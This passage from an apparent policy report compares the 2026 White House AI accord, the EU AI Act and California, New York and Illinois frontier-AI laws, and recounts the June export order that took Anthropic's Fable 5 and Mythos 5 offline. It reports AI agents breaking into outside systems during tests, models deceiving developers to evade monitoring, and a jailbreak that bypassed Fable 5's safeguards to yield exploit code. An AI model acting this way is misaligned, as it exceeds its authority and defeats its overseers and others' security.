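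Earlier in September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all supported slowing down, but even pressure from the industry had not been enough. Members of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no action from Congress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said, as quoted in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026).

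By 8 December, Congress had passed none of these bills. Any not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The case for a voluntary accord

Supporters of the accord can point first to its speed. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and he and five other executives signed the accord 17 days later. Senate negotiators had spent longer than that without agreeing on a bill. But the accord was quick partly because it required so little. The executives had talked about slowing down, but the accord set no limit on the pace of development.

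Voluntary terms are also easier to change. The companies can revise their standards at the next meeting, whereas Congress may take years to amend an outdated law. This flexibility is useful because tests of AI systems quickly become obsolete, but the companies could also use it to weaken a standard that has become expensive to meet.

Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Supporters of this approach worry that regulation would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). His refusal removes one way of getting Chinese companies to accept the same rules.

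The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A strict limit on research compute could delay American companies by a year or more. A 45-day review would delay them much less, especially since engineers can keep working on the next model while reviewers examine the finished one. In Gan's baseline, a company that fell 45 days behind would give each rival about 12% better odds of beating it to the prize. If every American company waited the same 45 days, their odds against each other would not change, and only foreign rivals would gain.

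### The case against relying on it

The accord has no penalty, so the dangerous design remains the better choice in the first payoff table and, as Gan pointed out, each company can still set its own speed. Some simulated developers in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' model broke their promises even when they faced a weak punishment, and under the accord a company faces none.

The accord could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might face a claim for deceiving them. If a company ignored an auditor's written warning of a danger, the warning would help a victim prove negligence. That makes the third layer more useful than it looks, but the legal risk also gives the company a reason to hire a lenient auditor or have its lawyers keep the findings vague.

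Microsoft, which did not sign, has rejected self-regulation. On 8 December its president, Brad Smith, published a report warning that the AI sector "will not save itself" and that the race "is being run without rules" (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). Microsoft wants legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government evaluations of advanced models, and a requirement that cloud companies know which customers are using AI models. Regulation would partly suit Microsoft, which can afford the cost more easily than a start-up can, but the cloud requirement would also apply to its own business.

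### How companies kept earlier promises

It is too early to know whether the companies will keep the accord, but there is evidence from an earlier set of promises. In July 2023, the Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023). Nine more companies joined later. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

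Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

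These scores measure disclosure, so a company that had excellent security but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero. The results are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises, but much better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they had. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet each commitment, and that governments should write commitments clearly enough to verify. The 2026 accord doesn't require that disclosure, and its commitments aren't clear enough to verify. If its auditors report only to company boards, researchers who repeat the scoring will have little public information to use.

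The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has a similar weakness. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

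Even perfect compliance would not prove that a promise had changed anything, because a company might have taken the same precautions without it. To find out, researchers need to compare companies that made the promise with similar ones that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) did this for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that poor performers joined to share in the programme's good name, knowing that it would not punish them. The AI accord is harder to study this way because nearly all the leading American developers signed it, leaving few comparable companies outside.

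## Reporting duties and fines in Europe, California, New York and Illinois

There is no fine for breaking the White House accord, but four laws set fines for frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act regulates many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover only frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following a single template. None of the four laws limits the speed of AI development or requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

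### What each law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two definitions. In both states, most duties fall on large developers, and only they can face the main fines. A start-up with billions from investors but revenue below that threshold could therefore train a frontier model without risking those fines.

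The European rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission can add other models to this group based on their abilities, number of users or the tools they can operate.

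| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | Summary of training data | Safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus audit results |
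| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
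| Start date | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for enforcement | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risks. In California it must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles risks from its internal use of the model. With each release, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

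The New York law requires slightly more than California's. The frameworks it requires must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California's need only describe how the company "approaches" it. A large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts with a new state office before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

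Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent firm every year to check that it complies with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law also sets rules for publishing the audit results (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

European law demands more of the model itself than the state laws do. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, to reduce the risks found, and to keep the model secure. A company can therefore break European law by being careless, while under the state laws a careless company faces penalties mainly if it hides something, makes false statements or fails to follow its own framework.

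Punishing that last offence resembles the scheme that Han, Lenaerts and colleagues simulated, in which only developers that break a promise are punished. A large company in California has to make a promise, which the simulated developers could refuse to do. But the company writes the promise itself, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Which incidents count

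The difference between 15 days and 72 hours matters only if an event is reportable at all. California and New York both define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
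3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents would probably not have met any of the first three conditions, since they apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Whether they met the fourth would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke. A company might therefore have no duty to report a similar escape, even though regulators need this kind of warning.

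The European definition of a "serious incident" has a lower threshold. It includes the death of one person and serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. It also includes irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, Article 55 does not set a deadline in days for reporting one.

The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the company decides that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, but none of these deadlines helps if the company does not notice the incident. Illinois developers report to both the state's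 emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

### When a fine deters

A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the developer gets caught and has to pay, F is the fine, and g is what it gains by breaking the rule. Consider a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year:

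| | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue | Expected fine with a 10% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three states, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $100,000 |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | $300,000 |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | 3% | $150 million |

The company earns $1 million in revenue about every ten minutes, and $1.5 billion in 11 days.

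Suppose the company could make an extra $200 million by skipping a month of safety tests that its framework requires. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum would deter it if the chance of being fined were above 13%, but not if the chance were only 10%. To deter it at 10%, the maximum fine would have to be above $2 billion.

The gain could also be much larger than $200 million. In Gan's baseline, a lab that takes an extra month when its rivals don't loses about 2.5% of its value because it is less likely to win the race. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $25 billion, or almost 17 times the European maximum in this example. The figure depends on Gan's disputed assumption that speed wins the prize, but a developer that believes it is in such a race will make a similar calculation.

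States fine each violation separately, so the fines can add up. But the total in New York would exceed $200 million only if a court found at least 68 violations.

Small fines are more useful for the simpler duties. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, so a company that hasn't is almost certain to be caught, and writing one costs a large developer very little. A fine of $1 million may well be enough to make it comply. A hidden incident is harder to detect because few people outside the company would know about it, and the company might avoid a scandal by keeping quiet. Breaking an internal rule on testing is also hard to detect. The same maximum fine applies to all three violations, although the company's gain and the chance of detection differ greatly.

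New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced amounts "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for the cut. If the chance of detection were 10%, even the original $30 million maximum would mean an expected fine of $3 million, so the cut made little difference to a company of this size.

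The European figure is a maximum, and the actual fine could be much lower. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently before fining it. The fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. In the example, a fine of a tenth of the maximum would be $150 million, and with a 10% chance of being fined, the expected fine would be $15 million.

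The ceiling is also based on the previous year's revenue, which helps fast-growing companies. If the company had doubled its revenue from $25 billion in one year, the maximum fine would be $750 million. The €15 million alternative is higher than 3% for any company with revenue below €500 million, so a start-up that avoids the main American fines because it has few customers could still owe up to €15 million in Europe.

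### Reputation, lawsuits and whistleblowers

A fine may be the smallest part of what a violation costs. If the news cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, nearly seven times the European maximum in the example. No one can predict whether investors would react that strongly, and they can react only to what they learn. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals, so a company that reports an incident promptly may suffer little public embarrassment. This encourages honest reporting, but it also keeps rivals and customers from learning which company had the problem.

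Lawsuits could expose information that companies withhold from the public. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but California and New York make them keep the full versions for five years. Someone harmed by a model could sue and ask the court for these versions, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery.

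The New York law gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place. A published framework could help them prove negligence, because it shows which precautions the company considered necessary. The frameworks will also help courts compare a company's precautions with its rivals'.

Whistleblowers can increase the chance of detection. California forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every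 quarter.

These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models might learn of a danger first, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protections cover reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists.

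In Europe, a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules (European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*). These companies know the model well, but they see only the finished version, not what happened in the laboratory. They may also depend on the provider they would be complaining about.

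Better detection adds most to the expected fine when the fine is large. In the example, raising the chance of paying from 10% to 30% would add $300 million to the expected European fine but only $200,000 to the expected Californian one.

### Losing access to the European market

*Article 93* also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. Suppose the developer with revenue of $50 billion earns a fifth of it in Europe. If withdrawal stopped all those sales, the lost revenue would equal the maximum fine within eight weeks. The threat would be stronger if European customers moved to a rival and did not come back.

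The article calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined, with the same 3% ceiling. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may negotiate with the company, and the Commission can make any promise the company offers to reduce a systemic risk binding. That would be an improvement on the promises in the White House accord, because breaking it could lead to a penalty.

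Withdrawing an AI model from the European market protects Europeans from that product, but it does not stop a developer in California from using it to build the next one. In Gan's model, much of the danger comes from that internal work. A Commission ban on sales would not keep a system that escaped from an American laboratory out of Europe.

### The first European inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the office had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions followed the break-ins and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office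 considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One of the security questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission can fine a company up to the same 3% for an incomplete or misleading answer.

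On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even if the investigations open soon, a fine may take a long time. The Commission first has to give each company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the company can then go to court.

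The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the official reasons for the exemption are to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Both incidents happened during tests, and legal experts quoted in October doubted that the Act covered them.

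People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale or use. Most development happens before release, so a broad reading of the exemption would leave that word with little effect.

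The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's computers is clearly acting outside the laboratory, but an unplanned escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. A third argument depends on which models took part. If a model was already on sale, the company can't easily claim that the test came before release.

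If the companies win this argument, the Act will do little about accidents in the laboratory, where new capabilities appear first. The American laws are clearer. California and New York both require a framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use.

There is less to report on state enforcement. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. On 1 January 2027, California will begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. These will be the first official public figures on how companies have used its reporting system.

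### Cost, conflicting rules and paperwork

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Critics of state regulation worry that companies will spend their time satisfying many slightly different rules. Some federal drafts would have overridden state AI laws altogether.

So far, the three states have kept the differences small. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws, and New York rewrote its law to match California's more closely. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York and California can also avoid duplication by accepting incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, as long as the company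 sends the state a copy or, in California, follows the designated rule. This will help only once a suitable federal rule exists. The objection would become much stronger if twenty more states passed laws with different definitions.

The European Act uses different concepts from the American state laws, so a developer that sells in both Europe and the United States needs separate legal assessments. It may not need separate safety tests, because the same experiment can support a report in the EU and one in California.

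Compliance also costs money. New York will charge large developers for its new office's expenses, and Illinois developers will have to pay their auditors. If these costs came to $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but up to 4% for one just over the $500 million revenue threshold. Companies below the threshold avoid most of these costs. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so much of the work is not new.

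To companies in a race, losing time would matter more than paying these sums. The state laws cause little delay, because a company can publish its report on the day it releases the model. They also set the same rules for all large developers. But because they cause so little delay, they do little to slow the race.

The most serious complaint is that the laws may create paperwork without making AI safer. A company could publish a framework that tolerates a high risk of catastrophe, follow it exactly and report everything on time without breaking any of the three state laws.

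Illinois requires a yearly audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test required by its framework, which would otherwise be hard to detect. Because the law also provides for publishing audit results, rivals and the public should learn more than they will from the White House accord. But if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, and not whether the framework is adequate, the audit has the same weakness as the accord's third layer.

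Publication can still put some pressure on a company with a weak plan. When Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 voluntary commitments, they often could not tell what companies were doing. Companies must now publish their frameworks and risk penalties for making false statements about them, so researchers can compare the frameworks. They could show, for example, that one developer stops at a level of danger its rivals accept. Regulators can then decide whether to require the better practice. New York's office can already add reporting duties, but it would need a new law to set a maximum level of risk.

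## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The state laws rely mainly on reports and fines, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to force two of the world's most capable models offline within hours.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack.

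Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and that a 24-hour scramble followed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) had published the story online by 12:25 a.m. the next day.

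Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters obtained a copy, in which Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic therefore knew from the letter what the government feared but not what to fix.

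The jailbreak may have been minor. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them completed it. The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Rasser noted in July that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

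On 26 June, Lutnick let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

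The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. But the think tank Third Way points out that the administration never explained its decision, so outsiders cannot tell how much the commitments, the classifier or a reassessment of the evidence contributed. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, which, if true, makes the original order harder to justify.

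When Mythos 5 came back online, only selected partners could use it. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 from the start, so these limits were not a lasting effect of the order.

### Is a prompt an export?

The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is how the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that the letter cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows the Commerce Department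 to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

Neither power fits a hosted model well. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to Fable 5 and a computer in the United States processes it, only the answer reaches France. The software never leaves the United States. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat this kind of remote access as an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department had none.

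The law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else. A blueprint for a missile part clearly qualifies, but the letter did not specify what Fable 5 was needed to develop, produce or use. The rule on military intelligence applies to named countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

The law's purpose supports the government's case more than its wording does. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, a hostile intelligence service could benefit as much from using it online as from stealing a copy. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern.

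No court has settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export law and that the executive branch needs clear permission from Congress to decide an issue this large. The Supreme Court had relied on a similar principle in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

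Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again. An 18-day order can do a lot of damage and end before a judge rules on it.

### A penalty without published criteria

The order worked far faster than a fine or a lawsuit could, partly because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Officials could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

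Acting quickly is valuable if a jailbreak gives attackers a dangerous new tool, because they can use it while officials check the evidence. But developers also need to know how to avoid a sanction. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion and the developer puts the chance of one at 10%. Better safeguards that cut that chance to 2% would be worth $80 million to the company. But if the chance depends mainly on who reports a flaw and which official handles the report, safeguards would save the company little, and it would have more reason to spend the money on lobbying.

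Anthropic had little way of knowing what would have been enough to avoid the order. It had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. The company does not think any developer can prevent every jailbreak, so it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

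Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A government could use such a scale to publish a threshold for action, though letting the companies choose that threshold would be unwise.

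Vague penalties can also discourage companies from reporting problems. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can trigger enforcement.

The order may have made other developers more cautious. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but two weeks after the shutdown it had good reason to take the request seriously.

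The order did not stop Anthropic from training a more capable model, just as a withdrawal from the European market would not. Anthropic's American employees could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their research. The ban on foreign employees using the models may have slowed that work, but any slowdown was a side effect, and the second letter lifted the ban for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

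The company had already faced a different federal sanction that year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover.

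On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March.

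Congress created the power to exclude risky suppliers mainly because it feared sabotage of military systems. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic had become hostile and might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered no evidence that it could.

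Two federal courts reached opposite results on parallel designations made under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she did not accept that it believed its own warnings. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating a contract and told Anthropic the two sides were "very close".

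On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

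A remark by Judge Gregory Katsas at the May hearing suggests why the judges disagreed. Anthropic's best evidence concerned a model it cannot change, the one already on the Pentagon's computers. But Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, pointed out that the Pentagon would soon need newer models, and that AI in three months would be "totally different" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Anthropic trains those newer models and could add new restrictions to them. That gives the Pentagon a real reason to want a second supplier, but a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a saboteur.

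In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

### Safety powers used for other ends

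Sanctions are supposed to discourage careless development, but the Pentagon's sanction penalized Anthropic for keeping a restriction that the company considered necessary for safety. This gives other developers a reason not to keep similar restrictions, even if one thinks that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army uses its tools. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

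The quarrel also made the June order look suspicious. Third Way asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers similar in capability to Fable 5. But the evidence of retaliation is weaker for the June order than in the Pentagon case. Officials had held friendly talks with Anthropic in April about an earlier Mythos model, they lifted the order in under three weeks, and they also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Without a published reason for the order, neither Anthropic nor the government can settle whether it was retaliation.

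This worry applies to any power strong enough to stop a dangerous model. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a reason to spread authority over AI beyond the president's officials.

### A review agency with graduated remedies

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, proposes that Congress make CAISI an independent agency. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside checks and written findings. If someone reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim before issuing a temporary order, then another 30 days to justify the order in writing. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

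The remedy would depend on what the reviewers found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

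If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is correct, Fable 5 would have needed only a patch and monitoring, and could have stayed online. But officials in June apparently believed they faced an acute threat. The scheme would not have prevented that disagreement, but it would have given someone with technical knowledge three days to resolve it. Three days may be too long to wait if attackers are already using a serious jailbreak, and it may not be enough time to investigate an unfamiliar model. Rasser's response to the second problem is that the agency would already know the model from reviewing it before release.

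He also distinguishes the job of judging a model from the legal power to act on that judgement, and wants Congress to provide both. The stalled Senate draft would have provided the power to block a model. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI review models and that the Commerce Department's export office restrict them only after a written CAISI finding.

The legal site Lawfare warns that licensing before release could stifle innovation and help Chinese competitors. Rasser replies that most of the 30 days would overlap with tests developers already run, and that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. Funding is another obstacle. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, while the Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

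The most serious objection is that the companies or the White House would come to control the agency. Rasser answers that the June order already shows what capture looks like, because a competitor's private report led to a shutdown with no independent check and no public record. (The report came from Amazon, which is not simply a competitor, because it also sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service.) His safeguards include fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, several competing evaluators, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and a date on which the agency closes unless Congress renews it.

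Rasser goes too far when he says the risk of capture would be strictly lower than it is now. An improvised order is rare and embarrassing, but an agency that reviews every release could quietly favour one company for years. Mandatory written findings are probably the best safeguard he proposes, because a court can test them. Judge Lin could compare Michael's memo with his emails and see that they did not match. Yet the appeals court in Washington relied largely on the same memo and upheld the Pentagon's decision, so written reasons will restrain officials only if judges are willing to question those reasons.

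## Agreements and threats between states

The June order worked because Anthropic is an American company. The same order could not have shut down a laboratory in China. The earlier example had ten developers, each 95% likely to build safely. If six of them were in one country and its government made all six perfectly safe, the other four would still leave a 19% chance that somebody builds the dangerous design, about half the original 40%.

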